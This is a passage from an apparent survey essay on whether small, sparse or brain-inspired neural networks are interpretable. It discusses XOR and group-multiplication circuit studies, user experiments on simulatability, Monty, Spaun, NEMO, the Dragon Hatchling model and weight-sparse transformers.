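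Another surprise in the two-unit network was that the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option, instead of towards zero, after an unrewarded trial. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to an ordinary learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This is a strong check on their reading of the network, because the rule also worked outside it.

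The researchers still had to analyze these networks after training to understand them, so the networks are not explainable by design. The analysis was easier because every input had an obvious meaning, unlike the features that reach the driving controller. The method also quickly gets harder to use as units are added. With two units, the researchers needed a map of arrows for each kind of trial, and with more than two, they approximated each step with a linear formula. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted human choices best, but the models of human choices that the researchers interpreted had only three or four. The most readable network was therefore no longer the most accurate, even in tasks with at most six actions.

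### Thousands of explanations for six units

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a small network has only one correct explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several different sets of intermediate steps give the same answers. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for the first input without the second and for the second without the first, and accept either case.

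The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR perfectly when run alone. They found 85. They then listed the ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the units' activity. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could hold its intermediate values. They counted a match if changing those units altered the output just as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found matches for both, 159 in total.

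Méloux and colleagues found that smaller networks had fewer explanations, but no network they tested had exactly one. When they increased the hidden layers from two units each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on, and a stricter test would also account for the units left out. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which give an investigator little evidence for ruling out explanations. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. But the problem isn't confined to XOR, because the researchers also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

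Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That seems right for prediction, since all the circuits compute XOR correctly. The reply is less convincing for correcting the network, because an engineer has to decide which unit to change, and the explanations disagree about what particular units do.

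### A dispute over shuffling five objects

Researchers have disagreed in the same way about a somewhat larger network, which has one hidden layer. Its input is two shuffles of five objects, and it has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles, combined in this way, the group S₅.

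Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each shuffle can be assigned one so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them, and scores each of the 120 possible answers by how well its matrix matches the product.

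For the main set of matrices in the example, the score is the number of objects that the candidate and the true answer put in the same place, minus one. The true answer scores 4. No other answer scores more than 2, because two shuffles that agree on four objects must also agree on the fifth. This pattern and a second one, based on whether a shuffle is odd or even, together explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs.

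Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of odd and even. They concluded that each neuron detects something narrower, such as whether the combined shuffle moves object 1 to place 5. This happens when the first shuffle moves object 1 to the place whose contents the second shuffle moves to place 5.

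A neuron can use addition to check whether the first shuffle moves an object to the place that the second shuffle moves it from. The five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle, and the opposite values for the second. If the first shuffle moves object 1 to place 2, and the second moves the contents of place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so the places match and object 1 ends up in place 5. If the second shuffle moves the contents of place 4 to place 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so they don't match. Enough of these checks together identify the combined shuffle.

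Both accounts predict similar outputs. The number of questions on which a candidate and the true answer both get a yes equals the number of objects they put in the same place. The scores Chughtai and colleagues found were therefore real, but they couldn't show which calculation produced them.

Stander and colleagues then tested their account by altering the network. Its neurons output zero for any negative sum, so a single neuron gives the same output for a negative sum, which means no, as for a sum of zero, which means yes. If a sum of zero is what matters, replacing negative sums with their absolute values should reduce the network's error. The error was already tiny, and this change made it much smaller.

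Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons combine. They proposed a stricter test, under which a good explanation should let a program guarantee the network's accuracy faster than trying all 14,400 questions. A program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every question. When they turned the explanation by Stander and colleagues into such a program, it could not guarantee any level of accuracy for any network.

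Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. They also repeated the earlier alterations on a network that Stander and colleagues' explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weaker evidence for that explanation than it had seemed.

Since then, researchers have got better at predicting what such networks will learn. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, when a network's neurons square their input, each neuron settles on a single basic type of matrix. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used neurons of the disputed kind in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. They calculated from the task alone that the network would come to rely on one of two equally good sets of 16 input dimensions, out of 120. Confining the network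 to one of these sets from the start cut the median training time from 64,050 steps to 150.

That prediction is impressive to make before training, but it concerns which information the network keeps. In half of their networks, Wu and colleagues couldn't explain how the neurons combine that information. All of these teams could test every possible input and were working on a problem that mathematicians understand thoroughly, but nobody has those advantages with a system that drives a car.

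### What people do with a smaller model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public, rather than expert investigators, estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people could see the weight on each feature, and others saw only the predicted price. The versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

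People who saw the two-feature formula with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights of the larger formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

The results for catching errors were less encouraging. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment.

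An engineer looking for faults would presumably do better than a member of the public who isn't. Still, the working definition of interpretability includes both prediction and correction, and here a small, visible formula improved only prediction. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) similarly found that the number of features in an explanation had no detectable effect on how well people could tell which of two models was more accurate.

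These experiments used features with ordinary names, so they were easier than a test on a network whose units have no names would be. It would be easy to run a comparable experiment on a brain-inspired controller. *ReShap* (2026), for example, gives 50 people a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man, shows them situations from the game, and asks which action the tree will choose.

### Measuring simulatability without people

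Such studies are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes replacing them with two measurements that a computer can make for any policy (a rule for choosing actions). These are the time the policy takes to choose an action and the memory it occupies.

It makes sense to measure both a model's time to act and its memory use. Time to act is a rough guide to the effort of following one decision, and memory to the effort of checking the whole model. For example, a balanced decision tree with about a million endpoints needs only 20 yes-or-no questions per decision, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A person could follow one decision in a few minutes but would need years to check the whole tree.

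Neither measure depends on whether the parts mean anything, so a policy could score well on both and still be as hard to understand as 19 unlabelled neurons.

The results also depend on what the researchers count. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) describes NEXUS, a system that plays the submarine game Seaquest with two to four written rules. It checks about three conditions per decision, while an earlier system had 16 rules and checked about 24. But the rules only choose between skills, which neural networks carry out. The paper acknowledges that its counts exclude these networks. The count of 19 neurons for the driving controller also excludes the network that processes the camera images.

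### How much a small network can hold

Seaquest also shows the limits of small policies. In the 2025 comparison of about 40,000 policies, no small policy solved the game, whose state consists of 180 numbers.

Small networks do well when a short rule covers the whole task. The shuffling problem has 14,400 questions with 120 possible answers each. If the answers were arbitrary, storing them would take 14,400 × log₂ 120, or about 99,000 bits. But they follow from a rule, so a network can store much less. Keeping a car in its lane is similar once another network has processed the image, because the controller needs to track only a few quantities.

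Much of what people know can't be derived from a rule. A composer's birthplace can't be worked out from the birthplaces of other composers, so a system that answers such questions has to store each answer or look it up. Suppose it must know a million unrelated facts, each with a million possible answers. Each fact takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so together they would fill about 625,000 parameters of 32 bits each, even with perfect storage. A person who checked one fact per minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years. Better wiring wouldn't shorten this much, because the time is spent checking the facts themselves.

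A million facts is a modest number for a system that people can ask about anything. Real language models are far bigger than this minimum.

A designer can keep the network small by moving the facts into a database. This is an improvement because database entries have labels and people can correct them one at a time. But someone still has to check the entries, and skills such as recognising a face are much harder to write down this way.

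People rarely need to inspect a whole system at once. Someone who wants to know why the million-endpoint tree made a particular decision has to read only 20 questions. A large system could be readable in the same way if it stored different kinds of knowledge separately and used only a few kinds for each decision.

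## Cortical models built from objects, locations and modules

Monty is a program that recognises objects using a separate map of each one, rather than one large set of learned weights shared across objects. It is the first system from the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that Jeff Hawkins set up to turn his theory of the neocortex into AI. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that it consists of one small circuit, the cortical column, repeated many times. Hawkins estimates that humans have about 150,000 columns and thinks that each one learns maps of whole objects.

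*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes how Monty copies this plan. A sensor module looks at one small patch of the world and reports a feature and its pose, meaning its location and orientation. A learning module, Monty's version of a column, stores these features at locations in a reference frame, which is a coordinate system attached to the object. A mug's handle therefore keeps the same coordinates when someone turns the mug.

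### Following a mug through recognition

Suppose Monty has one learning module, trained on a red mug and a red soup can, and its sensor lands on the side of the mug. The sensor module sends a message in which an observer can read every field: the location, three arrows showing the surface's orientation, optional features such as colour, a confidence rating and the sender's name.

The learning module then lists its hypotheses, each specifying an object, its orientation, and the point on it that the sensor is touching. At this stage, every stored point on both objects is a candidate. An observer can plot the hypotheses as dots on a picture of each object and colour each dot by the amount of evidence for its hypothesis.

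When the sensor moves, the module works out where each hypothesis would now put it:

new location = old location + R⁻¹ × movement

R is the hypothesised rotation. If the mug is lying on its side, a movement to the right might run from the base to the rim. The module compares what it senses with what it has stored near the new location. Shape can raise or lower the evidence by up to 1, and finding no stored point nearby also lowers it by 1. Features such as colour can raise the evidence by up to 1 but never lower it, because a mug can be any colour.

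With invented numbers, the evidence might develop like this:

| Observation | Mug, handle on right | Mug, handle on left | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, curved side | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Further up the side | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Handle, on the right | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Monty can work out where to look to tell two objects apart, rather than relying on luck. The module can overlay the two most likely objects and find the point on one that is farthest from any point on the other. For a mug and a can, that point is on the mug's handle. The module sends that point to the motor system as a goal state, in the same message format, so an observer can see where Monty is about to look and which two hypotheses the movement is meant to distinguish.

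The designers also set a threshold for stopping. With a threshold of 20%, any hypothesis with evidence above 4.7 − 0.94 = 3.76 would still be possible. Only one hypothesis is above that level, so Monty reports a mug with its handle on the right.

If Monty has several sensors, their modules vote. Before sending its hypotheses, a module shifts them by the distance between the two sensors, so each vote specifies where on the mug the other sensor should be. The receiving module adds evidence to those of its own hypotheses that match the vote. Votes contain objects, poses and evidence, but not the features behind them. Someone reading only the votes could see that a module favoured the mug, but would have to read the module's own record to see that it had mistaken a shadow for a handle.

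Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, points out that Monty's evidence ranks the hypotheses but isn't a calibrated probability. Totals of 4.7 for the mug and 1.8 for the can don't make the mug 2.6 times as likely. Unlike the weather agent's belief of 0.66 in rain, these totals don't give a reader an idea of how often Monty would be wrong.

### How well Monty recognises objects

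In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, one at a time. Monty had learned each object from 14 orientations.

| Test | Correct | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar orientations, noisy sensing | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, noisy sensing | 88.1% | 6° |
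| The same, with every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most relevant to interpretability. A reader of Monty's rules for updating evidence could have predicted that it would still recognise recoloured objects, because a colour mismatch subtracts no evidence. AXIOM, by contrast, treated recoloured objects as new ones. Colour still affects Monty's recognition, because a match adds evidence and so favours objects of the matching colour. Clay and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness the year before.

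The goal states are easy to read, but they made little difference to performance. With a sensor that follows surfaces like a fingertip, they raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting reduced the number of steps much more, at about the same accuracy.

These tests used objects at rest. Goria, who works outside the project, added the standard equations for moving rigid bodies and tested the extended Monty on simulated boxes that look and feel identical but have different masses hidden inside. After observing a few throws, it could tell which box it was. An observer can now read more quantities for each object, including its mass and centre of mass. But free flight can't reveal an object's total mass, because heavy and light things fall equally fast. An observer could therefore read a value for the mass that isn't based on any evidence from the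 throws.

All of this measures recognition, not whether people could predict Monty's mistakes or repair them.

### What the project claims

The project makes modest claims about interpretability. Clay and colleagues write that explicit three-dimensional maps make Monty easier to visualise, interpret and debug, but they don't believe the brain stores such maps. They left many components unbiological so that they could understand the whole system, and may later substitute "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components".

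This candid admission undercuts the idea that Monty is readable because it resembles a cortex. Its designers made it readable by departing from biology, and they expect that moving closer might make it less so. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) already proposes moving closer. It objects that Monty stores each observation as a static list of numbers and discards the order of arrival, which the theory treats as fundamental, and it proposes encoding observations in the order of spikes instead. An observer would then have to decode the spikes to recover what can now be read directly from a message.

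In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, an interview with him and Clay, Hawkins bases his case for safety on the system's lack of drives rather than on anyone's ability to interpret it. He compares the neocortex to a map, which has no goals of its own. He says aggression and other drives come from older parts of the brain, which the project doesn't copy. He concludes that the technology carries no risk in itself, though people must be careful about how they apply it and what goals they give it.

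The comparison to a map is weaker than it sounds, because Monty's modules already set goals for the sensor, and Clay and colleagues want future modules to break large tasks into smaller goals for one another. Some of those smaller goals could be harmful even if the overall task is harmless. In *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, Steven Byrnes complained in 2019 that Hawkins dismissed the risk of human extinction from AI without apparently having heard the arguments for it. A better argument for safety, which Hawkins doesn't make in the interview, might be that goal states are explicit messages, so a developer could check them before the motor system acts.

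### A brain model with a key

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012, has much more realistic neurons than Monty. Its 2.5 million neurons communicate in spikes. It takes images of digits as input, performs eight tasks, such as remembering a list or completing a pattern, and writes its answers with a simulated arm.

For most of Spaun, the designers chose what each group of neurons should represent and calculate, and a program worked out the connections. To store a number between −1 and 1, for example, they can take a hundred neurons and give each a random firing curve, some rising with the number and some falling. The program then finds a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum of their firing rates is as close as possible to the number. If the next group should hold the number's square, the program instead finds weights that approximate the square and builds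 them into the connections.

Spaun stores the list "4, 7" as a single pattern:

FIRST ⊗ FOUR + SECOND ⊗ SEVEN

Each word stands for a fixed list of several hundred numbers, and ⊗ combines two such lists into a third of the same length. Undoing the combination with SECOND gives a list close to the one for SEVEN. Most neurons in the memory help to store both digits, so they have mixed selectivity. The designers can still read the memory at any moment because they have the lists for FIRST, SECOND and the digits. A neuroscientist who recorded the same neurons without those lists would have much the same difficulty as one recording from a monkey.

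Knowing the calculation that Spaun's neurons were designed to perform does not fully explain its behavior. The neurons only approximate that calculation, and the errors build up, so Spaun forgets items in the middle of a long list more often than those at the ends, as people do. Its visual system also learned its own features from images.

### Words that a model learns for itself

NEMO leaves more to learning. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2025) starts with areas of randomly connected neurons. At each step, only the neurons that receive the strongest input in their area fire. If one neuron fires just after another that connects to it, the connection gets slightly stronger.

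The designers name the areas and decide which ones connect. PHON contains the sounds of words, VISUAL contains the appearance of objects, and MOTOR contains actions. LEX₁ and LEX₂ start blank, but LEX₁ has stronger links to VISUAL and LEX₂ to MOTOR. The system then receives sentences such as "the dog jumps" while the patterns for a dog and for jumping are both active, so nothing marks which word is the noun. Over many sentences, however, "dog" always occurs with the pattern for a dog, while the actions vary.

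After about ten sentences per word, each noun has a stable group of neurons in LEX₁ and each verb has one in LEX₂. In one test, "dog" had appeared with seven verbs. Repeatedly activating its sound brought back the same neurons in LEX₁, but only about 30% of the active neurons in LEX₂ stayed the same.

Nobody can tell from the design which neurons represent "dog", because random wiring and learning select them. An observer has to activate the sound and see which neurons respond. This is analysis after the fact, although an easy case, since the designers supplied the sounds.

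The wiring between areas is more informative, because it can be used to predict behaviour. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou use it to prove that if fewer than half the sentences have an object, NEMO will never learn a language that puts the object before the subject, however many sentences it receives.

Comparing these systems suggests that readability depends more on who chose the representation than on how closely it resembles a brain. Monty has no neurons, yet its maps are the easiest to read. Spaun's neurons are realistic, but its designers can interpret their activity because they chose the code. NEMO's word groups can't be read until someone works out what each one represents. Three systems are too few to establish a rule. Designers can also choose a representation without writing its contents by hand. Monty learns the shape of a mug, but in coordinates that people already understand,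 so a person can recognise the plotted shape without a label.

### Whether the cortex uses the same maps

Proponents can answer that the designers chose well because they followed the cortex. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) links interpretability to the separation of cortical areas, citing areas that specialise in faces, motion and colour. Animals keep track of their position in a room with grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. Hawkins makes the stronger claim that the neocortex uses similar cells to map objects in reference frames. In 2019 Byrnes wrote that there was "some" evidence for such cells in the neocortex. Hawkins now says researchers have found them everywhere they have looked.

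He may be right that the cortex stores objects at locations, but that wouldn't make the cortex as readable as Monty. In a simplified example from Byrnes, three groups contain 9, 10 and 11 grid cells, and one cell in each group is active. A step to the right moves the activity in every group to the next cell, or from the last cell back to the first. If cells and positions are numbered from zero, position 8 is (8, 8, 8), position 9 is (0, 9, 9) and position 10 is (1, 0, 10). The 30 cells can distinguish 990 positions this way.

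The grid-cell code is efficient but hard to read without knowing the sizes of the groups. Each new room or object also starts from a random position, so the same three cells could represent the rim of a mug or the corner of a kitchen. Clay and colleagues list grid cells as a possible replacement for Monty's coordinates.

Engineers also don't need neuroscience to think of using coordinates. Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty with established robotics methods in which a robot maps its surroundings while tracking its own position, and with a 2014 system that recognised objects by working out where its camera was relative to them. Hawkins also makes the much bolder claim that the brain represents everything in reference frames, including mathematics and democracy.

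### Abstract concepts and thousands of modules

Hawkins admits in the interview that he has only part of the answer for abstract concepts. He suggests that people might arrange history by place or by date, and that a mathematical operation might be a movement from one idea to another. A reference frame for history with dates along one axis would be as easy to read as a map of a mug. If the system learned its own axes, their meaning could be as unclear as that of other learned variables.

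Some concepts don't fit ordinary coordinates. Clay and colleagues mention a family tree as an abstract space that a module might learn. Suppose "mother" and "father" are each a fixed movement through that space, as "up" and "left" are on a mug. Going up and then left leads to the same point as going left and then up, so a person's mother's father would have to be in the same place as their father's mother. To keep the two grandparents apart, the module would need a space where the order of movements matters, which would be harder to draw.

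A large number of modules creates a different problem. In the theory, columns for touch and vision each have their own model of a mug instead of sharing one. If a large system of this kind had learned something false about mugs, an engineer might have to correct it in hundreds of modules, and the uncorrected ones would keep voting against the corrected ones.

An engineer would also have many votes to read. In the published tests, every module votes with every other, which gives 56 one-way connections for eight modules and 999,000 for a thousand. The common format helps because an engineer can tabulate each module's leading hypothesis. This works well if the entries are familiar objects such as mugs and cans, but less well if an entry is "object 4,317" at a location in a space the module created.

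Byrnes guessed that interpreting one second of thought in a system with as many columns as a human brain might take 1,000 person-years. One column might have 2,000 active neurons, representing ten concepts at once. For each concept, an analyst could look up when its code first appeared and which words and images it connects to. At 2,000 hours a year, 1,000 person-years is about 13 hours per column, which doesn't seem excessive for ten unfamiliar concepts.

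## Sparsity, locality and other brain-like constraints on larger networks

Monty and Spaun are interpretable mainly because their designers chose their representations. Most networks learn their own, but a designer can still restrict what they learn, for example by penalising activity or removing most of the connections. Brains have similar restrictions, since firing uses energy and long nerve fibres take up space. If such restrictions made learned units easier to interpret, they could help people understand networks too large to label by hand.

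### Units that cannot go negative

A neuron can't fire a negative number of times per second, and every spike costs energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, applied both facts to artificial networks. Their networks learn by minimising a sum of four terms:

L = L_nonneg + L_activity + L_weight + L_prediction

- L_nonneg penalises negative activity. A network whose units output zero for any negative sum doesn't need this term.
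- L_activity adds up the squares of the units' activities, as a measure of energy.
- L_weight adds up the squares of the connection strengths. Without it, the network could shrink its activity to almost nothing and compensate with enormous weights.
- L_prediction is the error on the task.

In the earlier example of a ball that varies in size and brightness, suppose the two factors are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If one unit carries size and another carries brightness, each needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. The average squared activity of each unit is its variance plus its squared baseline, or 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, so the total for the pair is 2.67.

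Rotating the axes gives a new pair of units, the first carrying 0.8 × size − 0.6 × brightness and the second carrying 0.6 × size + 0.8 × brightness. Together they hold the same information as the original pair. The first unit drops to −1.4 when the ball is as small and as bright as possible, and the second can also reach −1.4, so each needs a baseline of 1.4. The new pair therefore uses 2 × (0.33 + 1.96) = 4.59. If negative activity were allowed, neither pair would need a baseline and each would use 0.67.

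The ban on negative activity therefore favors size and brightness over the rotated variables, which the pictures alone could not do. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the ban is a built-in assumption. The proof by Whittington and colleagues also assumes that the factors are independent, have equal variances, and all range from −a to a for the same a. (A bell curve has no lowest value, so no baseline would be high enough to prevent negative activity.) Each unit's activity must also be a linear function of the factors (a weighted sum plus a constant).

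The published version of their second theorem, which covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, left out this last assumption. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample with four units. One is active when size plus brightness is positive and another when it is negative, and the other two do the same for size minus brightness. None needs a baseline. This code uses half the energy of the best linear code with equally large output weights, yet every unit mixes the two factors. A similar code with separate units for large, small, bright and dark would use the same energy, so the energy penalty no longer favours either.

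This is a serious gap, because units that output zero for negative sums can easily form such a code. For realistic networks, the evidence has to come from experiments, which so far are encouraging but small. In a linear network with six factors, the units separated only when all the constraints were present. Penalties that only encouraged sparse activity did not separate them. With nonlinear data, the early layers of a deep network stayed mixed and the later ones separated. On a standard image set of coloured shapes, the constrained networks generally scored higher for disentanglement than the β-VAE.

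In a follow-up, *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed that the factors don't have to be independent for separate units to be the best code. It matters more whether the factors' extremes occur together. Compare one unit that adds size and brightness with two units that carry them separately. If some balls are both as small and as dark as possible, the mixed unit needs a baseline of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the energy, while the separate units add 1² + 1² = 2. If instead no ball is extreme in both respects and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit adds only 1.44, so mixing uses less energy. Removing a single example from one of their datasets changed the best code from separate to mixed.

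Real data lack many combinations of factors, and designers rarely know all the missing ones. A network could therefore mix two factors that people would consider distinct, just because one combination never appeared in training.

### A language model with sparse positive activity

In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) describe a language model they built at the company Pathway as "designed for interpretability". The activity of its units is never negative and is usually zero. On language and translation tasks, versions with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters performed about as well as equally large models with the design of GPT-2. GPT-2 is an early transformer, the standard kind of language model.

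Some of the model's connections are fixed after training, and others act as a short-term memory that changes as the model processes text. When activity in one neuron leads to activity in another, the short-term connection between them grows by the product of the two activities. A neuron with zero activity adds nothing, so most of these connections stay the same at any given word. If one of them strengthens sharply whenever a certain topic comes up, a person can try to name it after that topic.

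Kosowski and colleagues took a model trained on proceedings of the European Parliament and searched one part of one layer for connections, which they call synapses, whose strength could separate sentences containing a concept from sentences without it. They report finding "a few" and show two, one for currencies and one for countries. The currency synapse responded to "livre sterling" in French as well as "British Pound" in English.

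They then ran a statistical test on the currency synapse alone. ChatGPT wrote 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. The synapse had a higher value for the currency sentence in about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence.

That is good evidence that this synapse responds to currencies, but it might also respond to prices or banks, because all the contrasting sentences were about politics. The researchers also didn't change the synapse to see whether the translation changed with it. And in one of their smaller models, a single group of 8,192 neurons has about 67 million possible connections, so testing one synapse provides very little evidence about the rest. The billion-parameter result is only about performance, so it isn't evidence that larger models are readable.

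There has been little progress on this since. In August 2026, Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) still relied on the currency synapse and the same statistical test, which it called "proof of interpretability even at small scales". That month an outside developer trained a 25.3-million-parameter version on Polish text but, according to CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), only to check that it could be trained and produce text. Nobody outside Pathway seems to have tested the synapses.

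Researchers at Anthropic had considered building sparsity into a network's architecture to avoid mixed units. In 2023 they reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their interpretability publication, that counterexamples had persuaded them this was not enough.

### Penalties for long connections

Brains also limit their wiring, mostly by connecting neurons that are close together. In 2023, Ziming Liu and colleagues imitated this with Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which gives each artificial unit a position and penalises connections for their length as well as their strength. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) reports that BIMT made networks more modular and easier to interpret with a slight loss of performance, though only on small tasks.

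Seet and colleagues point out that the positions in BIMT are arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, can change the lengths of those connections in the diagram, but it doesn't change what the network computes. The penalty on length can still help a reader by removing connections and arranging the rest in visible groups, but it doesn't reflect any physical limit on the computer.

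Seet and colleagues would like to make the limit physical. They argue that modern chips encourage opaque models because they can exchange huge amounts of data quickly, so designers can afford to let everything interact with everything else. Their main analogy is the additive model:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A person can plot each function f separately to see what each input contributes. This stops working once the inputs interact, because 20 inputs have 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations of two or more. On hardware with slow links between its parts, designers would have to use fewer interactions, and each part would have to do more of the computation itself.

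However, more powerful parts may be harder to understand. Even a machine with ten parts and few links is not very readable if each part computes something complicated. Seet and colleagues recognise this and propose an additional penalty on complicated interactions. But a designer could apply that penalty in software on an ordinary chip, so it isn't clear how much the slow links would contribute. Seet and colleagues support their proposal with a survey of possible hardware, but they do not build or test such a system.

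They also doubt that brains are interpretable in this sense, because the functions that neurons compute, for instance in their dendrites (the branches that receive signals), don't match the functions people use in mathematics. They think locality offers the more modest benefit of control. For example, doctors can change a patient's behaviour by electrically stimulating one brain region without understanding what it computes.

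### Transformers with most of their connections removed

The strongest results for sparse wiring come from OpenAI researchers who did not appeal to the brain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, wanted to discourage superposition. If each unit can connect to only a few others, it is harder for a network to spread one concept over many units. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had only about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

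They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they used a program to search for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while every other unit was held at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

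1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections in the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think a person could work out what these components do without knowing the task in advance.

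Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages its activity over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This suggests that a longer list could fool the model by lowering the average. With invented numbers, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 items of text, but only 0.05 among 40. If the threshold is 0.1, the model will mistake the longer nested list for a flat one. The real model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

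The working definition of interpretability requires this kind of prediction. However, the bracket circuit was much harder to isolate. Its main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

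A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones, and they had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A readable model might therefore help researchers understand an unreadable one. But they tried this on only two simple tasks, and it worked less well on the second.

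### An outside test of single weights

The circuits show that some parts of a sparse model are readable when someone knows which task to look for. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many weights have a meaning across all the text the model handles. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, which they then tested on new text.

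Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's error by 0.10. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the error 0.01 above normal, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves the error 0.08 above normal, the other places account for 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, and the pass mark is 0.75. A rule that covers more than half the text fails automatically.

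| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model didn't have one. Many of these weights have almost no effect on the model, but even among the high-impact weights in the sparse models, only about a quarter had a reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

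### Dendrites, and interpretability by definition

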